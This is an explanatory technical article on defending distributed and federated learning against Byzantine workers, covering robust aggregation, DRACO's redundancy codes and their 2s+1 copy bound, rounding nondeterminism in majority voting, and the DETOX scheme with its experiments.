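# Redundancy and data shuffling as defences against Byzantine attacks, and their conflict with low-communication federated learning

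## What is a Byzantine attack, and what does federated learning change?

Distributed machine learning trains one model on many computers at once. Usually a central server holds the model, and other machines, called workers, compute how to improve it. A Byzantine worker is one that may send the server anything, because it is broken or because someone hostile controls it. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. A server can protect itself by limiting how far any one worker's result moves the model, or by giving the same work to several workers and comparing their answers. Comparing answers suits a data centre fairly well, because the operator owns the training data and assigns it to machines. It suits federated learning much less well, because the data stay with the phones, hospitals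 or banks that hold them.

### Training with a server, and how one worker can wreck it

A model is a list of d numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a measure of the model's errors on the training data. The gradient is another list of d numbers, one for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter grows, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. With N workers, each round of distributed gradient descent runs as follows. The server broadcasts the current parameters w. Worker i computes the gradient gᵢ on its share of the data and sends it back. The server averages the gradients and takes a step of size η:

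w_new = w − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Each worker usually computes its gradient on a small random sample, so honest workers' gradients differ slightly even when all the data come from one pool.

Suppose there are five workers and the model has a single parameter. Four honest workers send 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.2. The fifth, if honest, would send 2.0, and the average would be 2.0. Suppose instead that an attacker controls the fifth worker and wants the average to be −3. The five numbers must then add up to −15, and the honest four add up to 8, so the attacker sends −23. The server moves the parameter in the wrong direction, and further than it would have moved it in the right one. To make the average any other value U, the attacker sends 5U − 8. If the model has d parameters, the attacker can do the same calculation for each one separately.

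*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that if the server combines the workers' vectors by any weighted sum with non-zero weights, one Byzantine worker can make the result any vector it chooses. Weighting workers by the amount of data they hold therefore gives no protection. Setting the Byzantine worker's weight to zero would protect the result, but the server would first have to know which worker is Byzantine.

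To hit −3 exactly, the attacker had to know what the other four would send. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the attacker knows this, knows the server's rule and can coordinate all the Byzantine workers. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, make much the same assumption. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, allow a fixed number of machines to misbehave in each iteration. The usual limits on the attacker are that at most s of the N workers are Byzantine and that the server is honest. Giving the attacker this much power is deliberately pessimistic. A proof that covers this worst case also covers sabotage, crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computations and bad network links. An attack can also be less crude than sending −23. Yin and colleagues point out that false messages of moderate size are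 hard to detect and can still do significant damage.

Most Byzantine attacks in this literature are untargeted, meaning the attacker wants the model to perform badly in general. A targeted attack, or backdoor, changes the model's behaviour on a few chosen inputs without reducing its overall accuracy, for instance by making it label green cars as birds.

### Two kinds of defence

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a statistic that a minority of workers cannot move far. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value received for each parameter. In the example the sorted values are −23, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.2, so the median is 1.9. The trimmed mean discards a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest; dropping one value at each end gives about 1.93. Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects the vector with the lowest score. A vector's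 score is the sum of its squared distances to its N − s − 2 nearest neighbours, which means two neighbours in the example. The value −23 scores more than 1,200, while 1.9 and 2.1 tie for the lowest score at 0.05, and Krum selects the one from the lower-numbered worker. Counting only near neighbours guards against collusion. If the score included distances to every vector, some Byzantine workers could send huge vectors to shift the centre of the whole group, and another could place its vector at the new centre and be selected. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum requires N > 2s + 2 and honest gradients that do not scatter too widely.

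All of these answers are close to 2.0, and none of them is 2.0. Some error of this kind is unavoidable as long as each worker holds its own separate data. Yin and colleagues analyse workers with n examples each, all drawn from the same source, and show that for strongly convex losses (roughly, bowl-shaped ones) no algorithm can beat an error of the order of

s / (N√n) + 1 / √(nN)

leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors. The term on the right is the ordinary price of having finite data. The term on the left is the price of the attackers, and it grows with their share of the workforce. The trimmed mean reaches this rate, so there is little left to gain from a cleverer statistic in that setting.

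Redundancy instead changes the setting by giving several workers the same data. With a replication factor r of 3, three workers compute the gradient of the same piece of data. Honest workers given the same data and parameters must send the same answer, so if two send 2.0 and one sends −23, the server takes 2.0. This is called exact recovery, because the server gets the same gradient as if no worker had been Byzantine. Data shuffling, the random reassignment of training data among workers, is related because the server also decides which worker computes on which data.

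Blanchard and colleagues rejected the classical form of replication, in which every machine processes the same sample, because the communication and computation would "defeat the entire purpose of distributing the work". Using three copies instead of N requires less computing, but still three times as much as without replication.

### What changes when clients own the data

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore et al., 2016) introduced the term federated learning for training in which each participating device, called a client, keeps its own data and sends the server only model updates. Its motivating examples were photos and typed text on phones, which are private and unlike the data a company could easily collect elsewhere. Google has used federated learning for next-word prediction and emoji suggestion on Android, and other groups have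 built systems for hospitals with medical records and for banks looking for fraud.

Phones and banks make very different clients. The survey by Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, calls the two settings cross-device and cross-silo, and compares them with a data centre along these lines:

| | Data centre | Cross-silo (institutions) | Cross-device (phones) |
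|---|---|---|---|
| Typical number of machines | 1 to 1,000 | 2 to 100 | Up to 10 billion |
| Placement of data | The operator can shuffle it freely | Fixed; each client holds its own | Fixed; each client holds its own |
| Availability | Nearly always on | Nearly always on | A fraction at any time; 5% or more drop out of a round |
| Participation | Can join every round | Can join every round | Probably once per training task |
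| Usual bottleneck | Computation | Computation or communication | Often communication |

In a typical cross-device task, the server picks between 50 and 5,000 devices for each round and needs 500 to 10,000 rounds. One corrupted phone can spoil an unprotected average in the round it joins, but the server may never pick it again, whereas a corrupted hospital can send false updates in every round.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new system for Google's Android keyboard in which phones upload encrypted training examples instead of computing gradients. Secure hardware on the server side decrypts the examples only for programs that Google has published in advance, and the people running the training cannot read the examples. Google's definition of federated learning, revised in 2024, allows this because it requires clients to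 keep control over their data and the programs that may use it, but does not require the data to stay on their devices. However, the conflict with redundancy arose under the older arrangement, in which clients compute updates and the server receives only those updates.

### Local steps and the scarcity of upload

The standard algorithm for the older arrangement is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues proposed in the same paper. The server sends the current model to a random selection of clients. Each client takes several training steps on its own data without communicating, then returns the resulting model. The server averages the returned models, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and starts the next round. If each client takes only one step, using all its data, this reduces to distributed gradient descent. Federated averaging also has the same weakness. Li, Ngai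 and colleagues (2022) note in *Blades*, a benchmark for attacks and defences, that a single Byzantine client can badly skew the average of the updates.

Local steps are meant to reduce communication, and they can reduce it greatly. McMahan and colleagues trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits split among 100 clients. When each client held a random sample of the digits, the one-step method needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, while federated averaging with about 1,200 local steps per round needed 18. When most clients held only two of the ten digits, the gain was smaller, from 483 rounds to 173 at best, and some settings were slower than the one-step method. Unequal data do not always reduce the gain. For a language model trained on Shakespeare, with each speaking role as a client, the number of rounds fell from 3,906 to 41. The researchers suspected that local training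 was especially useful there because a few roles had many lines.

In a data centre, the network is fast and computation is the main constraint. On phones, the main constraint is communication. Each phone holds little data and has a decent processor, but McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 megabyte per second or less, and only while charging on unmetered wi-fi. Home connections also upload more slowly than they download. Konečný, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Federated Learning*, cited average American broadband speeds of 55.0 megabits per second down and 18.9 up. Those figures are old, but the asymmetry is still a standard assumption. *TAMUNA* (2023), which introduces a more recent communication-saving algorithm, also treats upload as the usual bottleneck.

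The largest language model in McMahan and colleagues' experiments had 4,950,544 parameters. At four bytes per parameter, one update would be about 20 megabytes, and 200 clients would upload about 4 gigabytes per round. The one-step method took 820 rounds to reach the target accuracy, or about 3.2 terabytes of upload. Federated averaging took 35 rounds, or about 140 gigabytes. Compression can cut this further. Konečný and colleagues kept 6.25% of an update's entries at two bits each, which shrank the compressed layers 256-fold and slowed training only slightly.

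Secure aggregation protects clients' privacy with a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of their updates but no single update. However, it increases the number of bits each client must send and hides the individual values needed to compute a median or take a vote.

### Why robust aggregation is not enough, and the open problem

Robust aggregation seems the natural defence for federated learning, since the server cannot hand out copies of data it does not have. But data heterogeneity, the differences between what clients hold, makes robust aggregation harder. If the four honest workers in the earlier five-worker example send −1, 0.5, 4 and 4.5, their average is still 2.0, but the attacker can now put the median anywhere between 0.5 and 4, instead of only between 1.9 and 2.1. A false value of −2 also no longer looks odd, because an honest worker sent −1. *ProDiGy* (2025),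 a paper on robust aggregation for clients with unlike data, makes the general point that severe heterogeneity can resemble an attack and can degrade the model even when no client is malicious. A known attack called A Little Is Enough hides false updates inside the natural spread of the honest ones. Avent and colleagues cite experiments by Fang and colleagues in which several robust aggregation rules did little to stop poisoned updates in federated learning.

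Redundancy is therefore useful as a defence, because it does not depend on honest clients resembling one another. In a survey first posted in 2019 and revised in 2021, Avent and colleagues observed that defences based on redundancy and data shuffling often come with rigorous guarantees. But they noted that these defences generally assume the server can access the data directly or shuffle them globally, and so do not carry over directly to federated learning. They cited DRACO (2018), which has workers compute redundant gradients; DETOX (2019), which combines less redundancy with robust aggregation; and a 2020 paper by Data, Song and Diggavi, which spreads encoded data over the workers. They named as an open problem how to reconcile such defences, which can increase communication, with federated learning, which aims to reduce it.

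That statement contains two conflicts, one over data and one over communication. The conflict over data arises for hospitals as much as for phones, since neither can simply pass raw records to a neighbour for checking. The conflict over communication depends on the setting. Twenty hospitals with good connections might well be able to send three updates instead of one, but for phones upload is often the limit already. Phones are also harder to use in a scheme that gives the same work to three particular machines, because the server must reach those machines again and get their replies. A cross-device server generally cannot address a phone individually or count on it to answer.

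## How many copies are needed to undo any attack?

A server needs 2s + 1 copies of each piece of work to recover the exact gradient no matter what s Byzantine workers send. It needs three copies to tolerate one Byzantine worker and eleven to tolerate five. In *DRACO*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018) proved that no scheme of this kind can use fewer copies, and they built a training system, also called DRACO, that uses this minimum.

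DRACO grew out of gradient coding, which Rashish Tandon and colleagues introduced in 2017 to deal with slow workers rather than hostile ones. The server gives workers overlapping pieces of the data, each worker sends a combination of its gradients, and the server recovers the full sum from whichever workers answer in time. *Binary Cyclic Gradient Coding* (Ou-azzou, Kissami and Bergou, 2026) describes the simplest version, which divides the workers into u + 1 teams, each holding the whole dataset between its members. If u workers fail to answer, at least one team is still complete, and the server adds up that team's messages. False messages are harder to deal with than missing ones, because the server can see which workers have not answered but not which have answered falsely.

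### Assignment, encoder and decoder

Suppose a training step needs the sum of N gradients, g₁ to g_N, one for each piece of data. A scheme in the DRACO framework has three parts.

- The assignment is a table with a row for each worker and a column for each piece. An entry is 1 if the worker computes the gradient of that piece and 0 otherwise.
- The encoder of worker j turns all the gradients that the worker has computed into a single vector zⱼ of d numbers, which the worker sends.
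- The decoder turns the N vectors that arrive at the server into one update.

The replication factor r is the number of ones in the table divided by N. Ordinary training fits the framework with r = 1: each worker computes one gradient and sends it unchanged, and the decoder takes the average. Robust aggregation keeps the same assignment and encoders and changes only the decoder. In DRACO each worker computes r gradients instead of one but still sends only d numbers, so copying multiplies the computation without lengthening the messages. (Some other codes use extra copies to shorten them.)

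A Byzantine worker sends zⱼ + nⱼ, where nⱼ can be any vector at all. The scheme tolerates s Byzantine workers if

D(z₁ + n₁, …, z_N + n_N) = g₁ + … + g_N

whenever at most s of the vectors n₁ to n_N are non-zero. Here D is the decoder. The attacker is as well informed and coordinated as the one that Blanchard and colleagues assume, and also has unlimited computing power. The equation must hold for every choice of s workers, so it covers an omniscient adversary who picks the most damaging ones.

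### Why 2s copies are too few

Suppose only 2s workers hold some piece of data, and they are divided into two teams of s, X and Y. For simplicity, the model has one parameter, and the gradient of this piece is either +1 or −1 while all the other gradients stay fixed. We can then compare two situations.

1. The true gradient is +1, and team X is Byzantine. Its members send exactly what they would have sent, as honest workers, if the gradient had been −1. Team Y is honest, so its messages fit +1.
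2. The true gradient is −1, and team Y is Byzantine. Its members send what they would have sent if the gradient had been +1. Team X is honest, so its messages fit −1.

In both situations, the messages from X fit −1 and the messages from Y fit +1. The other N − 2s workers do not hold the piece, so they send the same messages either way. The server receives the same N vectors in both situations, so a deterministic decoder must return the same answer. But the correct sums differ by 2, so that answer is wrong in at least one situation. A randomized decoder is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two situations.

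The argument also works with fewer than 2s holders, using smaller teams. It assumes nothing about the encoders, so a cleverer code cannot avoid the requirement. It applies to each piece separately, so extra copies of one piece cannot make up for too few of another. A piece can have at most N holders, so 2s + 1 cannot exceed N, and exact recovery always requires an honest majority.

The proof applies when the server must recover the exact gradient wherever the attackers are placed, and cannot recompute results itself. Partial protection is possible with less redundancy if an approximate gradient is enough or if the attackers are assumed to be placed at random. If the server can recompute doubtful results, s + 1 copies are enough.

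### Detecting an error takes fewer copies than correcting it

*Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations* (Rajesh, Karamchandani and Prabhakaran, 2025) describes what the server can do with different numbers of copies when up to s workers are Byzantine. With s copies or fewer, every holder of a piece may be Byzantine, and if they all report the same false value, the server cannot detect the attack. With s + 1 copies, at least one holder is honest, so any false value conflicts with a true one. The server then knows that somebody sent a false value, but may not know who. With 2s + 1 copies, at least s + 1 holders are honest, so the true value has a majority.

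If s = 2 and there are four copies, two workers could report 2.0 and the other two −23, and either pair could be the Byzantine one. With a fifth copy, at least three workers must report the true value, so the majority is correct.

To tolerate u missing answers, the server needs u + 1 copies, the same number it needs to detect u false ones. With three copies, it can therefore tolerate two workers that fail to answer, or one that answers falsely. To tolerate s false answers and u missing ones in the same round, it needs 2s + u + 1 copies, so that at least 2s + 1 answers still arrive.

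### The repetition code

Chen and colleagues give two schemes that reach the lower bound. The first, the repetition code, divides the workers into N/r groups of r = 2s + 1 workers. Each worker in a group computes the gradients for the same r pieces and sends their sum. The server takes a majority vote within each group and adds up the majority results.

With nine workers and s = 1, there are three groups of three. Suppose worker 5 is Byzantine and sends −50:

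| Workers | Pieces computed by each | True sum | Messages | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 6.1 | 6.1, 6.1, 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 | 5.8 | 5.8, −50, 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 7, 8, 9 | 6.1 | 6.1, 6.1, 6.1 | 6.1 |

The three results add up to 18.0, and dividing by nine gives an average gradient of 2.0, the same as if worker 5 had been honest. A second Byzantine worker in another group would also be outvoted. But if it were in worker 5's group, it could also send −50, and the two would outvote the honest worker. Since the attacker chooses which workers to corrupt, three copies guarantee protection against only one Byzantine worker.

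For a model with millions of parameters, each majority vote compares very long vectors, so the number of comparisons matters. DRACO uses the method from Moore's *A Fast Majority Vote Algorithm*, which needs at most twice as many comparisons as there are messages. The server goes through the messages in order, keeping one candidate and a counter. A message equal to the candidate raises the counter by one, and a different message lowers it by one. When the counter is zero, the next message becomes the candidate. If some value has a majority, it is the candidate at the end. The server's work is therefore proportional to N·d. Chen and colleagues report that Krum, the selection rule of Blanchard and colleagues, requires work on the order of N²(d + log N) because it compares every pair of workers.

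### The cyclic code

Unlike the repetition code, the cyclic code does not need N to be a multiple of 2s + 1. Workers and pieces are both numbered from 0 to N − 1. Each worker computes 2s + 1 consecutive pieces, starting with the one that has its own number and wrapping around to piece 0 after piece N − 1. With nine workers and s = 1, worker 0 computes pieces 0, 1 and 2, worker 1 computes pieces 1, 2 and 3, and worker 8 computes pieces 8, 0 and 1. Three workers compute each piece, but no two workers compute the same three pieces, so the server has no identical messages to count. Instead, it looks for a pattern that all the honest messages fit.

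Each worker multiplies its gradients by fixed complex coefficients and adds the results. The coefficients come from the matrix of the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of N numbers as a sum of N regular waves. Chen and colleagues build the coefficients from N − 2s of the waves and leave the other 2s unused. Honest messages therefore contain nothing on the unused waves, so anything the server finds there must come from Byzantine workers. The decoder works in four steps.

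1. The server draws a random vector f of d numbers and takes its inner product with every message, which reduces each message to one number. Let tⱼ be the contribution of worker j's false addition nⱼ to that number. It is zero for an honest worker and, with probability 1, non-zero for a worker that has sent something false.
2. The server computes the components of these N numbers on the unused waves. The honest parts cancel, which leaves 2s values:

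   hₖ = (1/√N) · Σⱼ tⱼ · exp(−2πi·jk/N), for k = N − 2s, …, N − 1

3. At most s of the tⱼ are non-zero, and for such a list each hₖ is a fixed combination of the s values before it. The 2s known values give s equations for the s weights in that combination. With the weights, the server extends the sequence to all N values and inverts the transform to obtain every tⱼ. The non-zero ones belong to the Byzantine workers.
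4. The server discards the messages of those workers and finds a weighted sum of the others in which every gradient appears exactly once. Any N − 2s honest messages are enough for this.

For s = 1, the third step uses the ratio h₈/h₇. If only worker j has sent something false, this ratio is exp(−2πi·j/9), a clockwise turn of 40j degrees. A turn of 160 degrees therefore means that worker 4 sent it. If h₇ and h₈ are both zero, nobody has sent anything false.

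The server has to keep f secret until it has received the messages. An attacker who knew f beforehand could choose a false addition whose inner product with f is zero, which the check would not detect. Complex-valued messages would take twice the bandwidth of real-valued ones, but Chen and colleagues avoid this by packing half of each gradient into the real part and the other half into the imaginary part.

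The cyclic code is more sensitive than voting to inexact arithmetic. Ou-azzou and colleagues note that codes with real or complex decoding coefficients amplify rounding errors as the number of workers grows. In their experiments with 100 workers, they tested codes designed to handle slow workers and kept only the largest 5% of each message's entries. Training diverged with two codes that use such coefficients and stayed stable with codes that only add messages.

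### What exact recovery guarantees

A training run with s Byzantine workers that uses DRACO produces the same model as a run with no Byzantine workers, if both start from the same model and use the same data in the same order. In the first round, the server obtains the same gradient in both runs, so it makes the same update. The second round therefore starts from the same model in both runs, and the same reasoning applies to every later round. Anything proved about the run without Byzantine workers, such as how fast it converges, is therefore also true of the run with DRACO.

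Robust aggregation produces updates that differ from the attack-free ones, so each combination of a rule and a training algorithm needs its own proof, often with assumptions such as a bowl-shaped loss that neural networks do not satisfy. By contrast, DRACO works with any algorithm that needs only a sum of gradients, including accelerated methods. It also doesn't assume that the pieces of data are similar, because the server compares only results computed from the same pieces.

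The guarantee covers the computation but not the data. Chen and colleagues count a worker as Byzantine if it does not return the correct gradient for the samples it received. If the samples are poisoned, all the honest workers will compute the same harmful gradient and outvote any worker that returns a different one.

### What it cost in 2018

Chen and colleagues tested DRACO on Amazon's cloud with 45 workers, of which 1, 3 or 5 were Byzantine, chosen at random in each iteration. They used two attacks. In the reversed-gradient attack, a worker that should send g sends −100g. In the constant attack, it sends a vector in which every entry is −100. They compared DRACO with plain averaging and with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the received vectors. Chen, Su and Xu had proposed a defence based on the geometric median in 2017.

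DRACO converged in every experiment. With the repetition code, it reached a given accuracy 2.2 to 6.1 times as fast as the geometric median for a simple network on handwritten digits, and 5.4 to 19 times as fast for a classifier of film reviews. For ResNet-18, an image classifier, under the reversed-gradient attack, it reached accuracies up to 88% between 2.6 and 5.5 times as fast, and the geometric median never reached 90%.

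They also timed the separate parts of an iteration for ResNet-152, a much larger image classifier. These are the averages in seconds with five Byzantine workers and the constant attack:

| Method | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding | Decoding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.64 | 27.99 | 0 | 0.09 | 29.7 |
| DRACO, repetition code | 20.81 | 39.36 | 0.24 | 7.74 | 68.2 |
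| DRACO, cyclic code | 23.08 | 39.36 | 5.94 | 6.64 | 75.0 |
| Geometric median | 1.72 | 39.74 | 0 | 212.31 | 253.8 |

The repetition code took nearly 13 times as long as plain averaging to compute gradients, slightly more than expected from eleven copies. (The groups cannot all have had eleven members, since 45 is not a multiple of 11.) The whole iteration took only 2.3 times as long, because communication took up most of the time in plain training. Communication also took longer with DRACO, but the copies do not seem to be the reason, since it took just as long with the geometric median, which used no copies.

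In another test, with 15 workers and ResNet-18, Chen and colleagues raised the number of Byzantine workers from 1 to 7. With seven, every worker has to compute the whole batch, but the time to reach 70% accuracy still did not rise much, again because communication took up most of the time.

These results date from 2018 and from cloud machines without graphics processors, so the exact ratios are a poor guide to training today. The comparison also makes DRACO look somewhat better than it should, because the geometric median is slow to compute. A coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean would have taken the server far less time. The lasting drawback is the extra computation. Where computing gradients is the bottleneck, as it usually is in a data centre, eleven copies mean roughly eleven times the work.

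### Do honest copies agree?

A majority vote relies on honest workers getting results that are identical to the last bit when they do the same calculation. On real hardware they may not. Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after almost every operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 16-bit arithmetic with the numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1. Adding the first two gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. Adding the last two first should give −65,503, but the format can't represent that number and rounds it to −65,504, so the total is 0.

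A graphics processor (GPU) adds many numbers in parallel, and different GPU models group them differently. Badash and colleagues describe a dot product of two short vectors that comes to 0 on an Nvidia L40S and 0.0020 on an Nvidia A100. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) finds that the last bits of a result depend most on the order of addition, but also on the precision of intermediate sums and where the hardware rounds.

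Such differences can make the vote fail. Suppose that in the second group of the nine-worker example, the honest workers send 5.8 and 5.8000001 and the Byzantine worker sends −50. No value has a majority. The one-pass method takes the first message as its candidate, drops it when the second differs, and returns the third. If the Byzantine worker's message comes third, the method returns −50. A second pass would show that no value has a majority, but the server would still have no result.

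How often this happens depends mostly on whether the workers use the same equipment. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran trained language models and obtained identical bits on different physical cards, even from different cloud providers. The GPU model, software, number format, batch size and way of splitting the model across GPUs all had to match. Changing the batch size could change the bits, because the software then divided up the sums differently. The only random differences came from atomic additions, in which parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

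Even identical equipment does not always produce identical results. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that when a language model was run twice on the same Nvidia GH200, the second run matched the first at only 30% of positions. Turning on the deterministic mode in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, did not help. The researchers traced the problem to one routine in Nvidia's software, and disabling it made the runs identical. Training adds further risks because it also computes gradients, where atomic additions are a common source of randomness, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese language model.

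A server that controls its workers can reduce the problem by putting identical machines with identical software in the same voting group. Different groups can use different hardware, because the server never compares answers across groups. This does not work for the cyclic code, whose check combines messages from all the workers. Small rounding differences would show up on the unused waves, and the server would need a threshold to distinguish them from an attack.

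### Accepting answers that are close enough

Another remedy is to count two answers as equal if they lie within some distance δ of each other. The server looks for s + 1 answers that all lie within δ of one another and takes one of them. At least one of the s + 1 is honest, so the result is within δ of an honest answer, but recovery is no longer exact. The attacker can introduce an error of up to δ in every group and every round, always in the most harmful direction, and the convergence proof has to allow for it. Badash and colleagues warn that a malicious provider could hide harmful changes among the differences that a checker tolerates.

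*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could change a model's output while staying within the rounding differences that a check tolerates. Its system compares the result of each operation in a neural network with a recomputed one, using two kinds of limit. One is the worst rounding error that floating-point arithmetic allows. The other is based on differences measured between four GPU models, and for language models it was 100 to 1,000 times tighter. The simulated attacker adjusted intermediate results within these limits. With the worst-case limits, up to 2.4% of attacks on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded. With the measured limits, none did, even when the limits were made three times looser, and no honest result failed the check.

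That result is encouraging, but it comes from attacks on finished models, where each attempt has to change a single output. In training, an attacker can push in the same direction for thousands of rounds, and the errors may add up.

### Making the arithmetic reproducible

The alternative is to make every machine round in the same way. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this with RepOps, a library that fixes the order of additions. Multiplying two matrices means computing many separate sums, which RepOps can still do in parallel because it fixes only the order within each sum. With RepOps, training a language model with about one billion parameters took 67% longer than with standard software on an A100, and 374% longer on the older and smaller T4. This first version handled only 32-bit numbers and one GPU per machine.

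Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, extended the approach to a full training run. They distinguish determinism, which means getting the same bits again on the same machine, from reproducibility, which means getting them on different hardware. For reproducibility they had to fix more than the order of addition:

- Some chips round once when they multiply and add, and others round twice. RepOps always rounds twice.
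- Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, so RepOps does the same on all hardware.
- Different chips produce different random numbers from the same seed. RepOps computes each one directly from the seed and its position in the sequence.
- The order of the training data, and the order in which the system adds up gradients from different machines, must not depend on how many machines take part.

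With this system they trained a language model of 1.6 billion parameters on 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Anyone can repeat a step of the training on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU or an Apple computer and get the same bits. But training was about five times slower than with optimised standard software. On a single server with eight GPUs, where communication slowed the standard software less, it was nearly seven times slower.

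Determinism slows programs much less when it is needed on only one kind of hardware. Yang and colleagues changed a compiler for GPU programs so that it always adds numbers in the same tree-shaped order. In 19 of 27 tests on two types of Nvidia GPU, the programs ran within 10% of their speed without a fixed order. *DeepSeek-V4* describes deterministic routines for both training and inference "with minimal performance overhead".

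In a data centre with uniform machines, exact voting adds little computing time beyond the copies themselves. If the workers have different hardware, exact voting also slows down each copy, so the two increases multiply. At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues measured, three copies would take about fifteen times the computing time of ordinary training and would still protect against only one Byzantine worker.

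## How much protection do a few copies give?

Three copies of each piece of work can remove most false gradients if the attacker cannot choose which workers to corrupt. If the attacker can choose, three copies may leave the server worse off than if it had not duplicated the work. The result then depends on how the server distributes the work and whether it uses disagreements between workers to identify the Byzantine ones. Exact recovery needs 2s + 1 copies to tolerate s Byzantine workers. With fewer copies, some false gradients can survive the voting, and the server relies on a robust aggregation rule to limit their effect.

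### Voting first, then robust aggregation

Rajput, Charles and colleagues (2019), in *DETOX*, combined voting with robust aggregation. Their scheme, also called DETOX, works as follows.

1. Before training, the server splits the workers at random into N/r groups of r workers, where r is odd. The groups stay the same throughout.
2. In each round, the server divides a batch of training examples into N/r pieces, one for each group. Every worker in a group computes the gradient of the same piece and sends it.
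3. The server takes a majority vote in each group. If no value has a majority, it records a zero.
4. The server sorts the winning gradients at random into a few clusters and averages each cluster.
5. It applies a robust rule, such as the coordinate-wise median, to the cluster averages and updates the model with the result.

Averaging within clusters makes the honest values less scattered before they reach the robust rule. It also saves time, because rules such as Krum compare every pair of inputs, and averaging leaves far fewer of them. But one false vote spoils the average of its whole cluster, so step 4 only makes sense if voting has already removed nearly all the false gradients.

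A group returns a false gradient only if at least (r + 1)/2 of its members are Byzantine and agree on what to send. Let ε = s/N be the Byzantine share of the workforce, and let F be the number of groups with a Byzantine majority. Rajput and colleagues prove that, if ε is below a certain constant, the expected value of F is of the order of

ε^((r−1)/2) · s / r

The expected number of groups with a Byzantine majority falls exponentially as the number of copies, r, grows, because each further Byzantine worker needed for a majority multiplies the probability by roughly ε. The total number of groups falls only as 1/r. The proof for five or more copies requires fewer than one worker in 40 to be Byzantine. For three copies, a separate lemma without that limit shows that the expected number of groups with a Byzantine majority is at most s(4ε − 2ε²)/3.

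An average does not exclude an unlucky draw, so the paper adds a corollary. If r is at least 3 + 2·log₂(s), then with probability at least 1 − δ, for any δ below one half,

F ≤ 1 + 2·log₂(1/δ)

The limit on F does not grow with the number of workers or attackers. The proof assumes that at most one worker in 80 is Byzantine. With 100 Byzantine workers among 8,000, the corollary requires 17 copies, while exact recovery would need 201. With 17 copies, at most nine of the roughly 470 votes are false at least 95% of the time. With five Byzantine workers, the corollary requires nine copies and at least 400 workers, while exact recovery needs only eleven copies. The logarithm therefore saves far more copies in a very large cluster than in a small one.

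The last main theorem concerns the error in the final gradient. If the robust rule is the geometric median, this error is of the order of σ·√(ln(1/δ)/b), where b is the number of examples in the batch and σ measures how much the gradients of single examples vary. No method could do much better than σ/√b even if every worker were honest. But the proof uses 128·ln(1/δ) clusters, which is more than 380 for δ = 5%, so this theorem too is about systems with at least a thousand workers.

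### Five Byzantine workers among 45

Rajput and colleagues ran their experiments with 45 workers, five of them Byzantine, and three copies. That makes 15 groups, and two Byzantine workers are enough to control one. If the groups are random, the probability that a given group has at least two is

(10 + 10 · 40) / 14,190 ≈ 0.029

Of the 14,190 ways to choose three workers from 45, 10 give three Byzantine workers and 400 give two Byzantine workers and an honest one. Byzantine workers therefore hold a majority in 410 of the possible groups, or about 2.9%. With 15 groups, that gives an average of 0.43 false votes per round, compared with five false gradients among 45 without copies.

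The groups do not change during training. If the Byzantine workers do not change either, as the paper assumes, the initial random assignment determines which groups vote correctly for the whole run. In about 60% of runs, no group has a Byzantine majority and every vote is correct in every round. In about 37%, one group's vote is wrong in every round, and in the remaining 3%, two groups' votes are.

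This set-up is well outside the corollary's conditions, because 11% of the workers were Byzantine rather than at most 1.25%, and there were three copies instead of nine. The high-probability guarantee therefore does not cover the experiments, but the lemma for three copies still applies and limits the average number of false votes to at most 0.70.

The hardest attack tested was A Little Is Enough, in which the Byzantine workers estimate the mean and standard deviation of each entry of the honest gradients, then send the mean plus a chosen multiple of the standard deviation. A median cannot reject values within the natural spread of honest ones, but a vote among copies of the same gradient can, because even a small change makes a copy differ from the others.

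The test accuracies, in per cent, show how much this matters. ResNet-18 sorted images into ten classes, and VGG13 sorted them into 100. Multi-Krum is a variant of Krum, and Bulyan is a stricter rule that combines selection with trimming.

| Robust rule | ResNet-18, rule alone | ResNet-18, with DETOX | VGG13, rule alone | VGG13, with DETOX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 43.7 | 86.2 | 8.6 | 59.5 |
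| Multi-Krum | 45.2 | 80.3 | 17.2 | 43.0 |
| Bulyan | 42.6 | 76.8 | 11.1 | 46.8 |

Against the cruder attack of sending reversed gradients, all the rules worked well even without copies. DETOX was still useful because it was faster. With the median, DETOX trained ResNet-18 to 90% accuracy in a fifth of the time.

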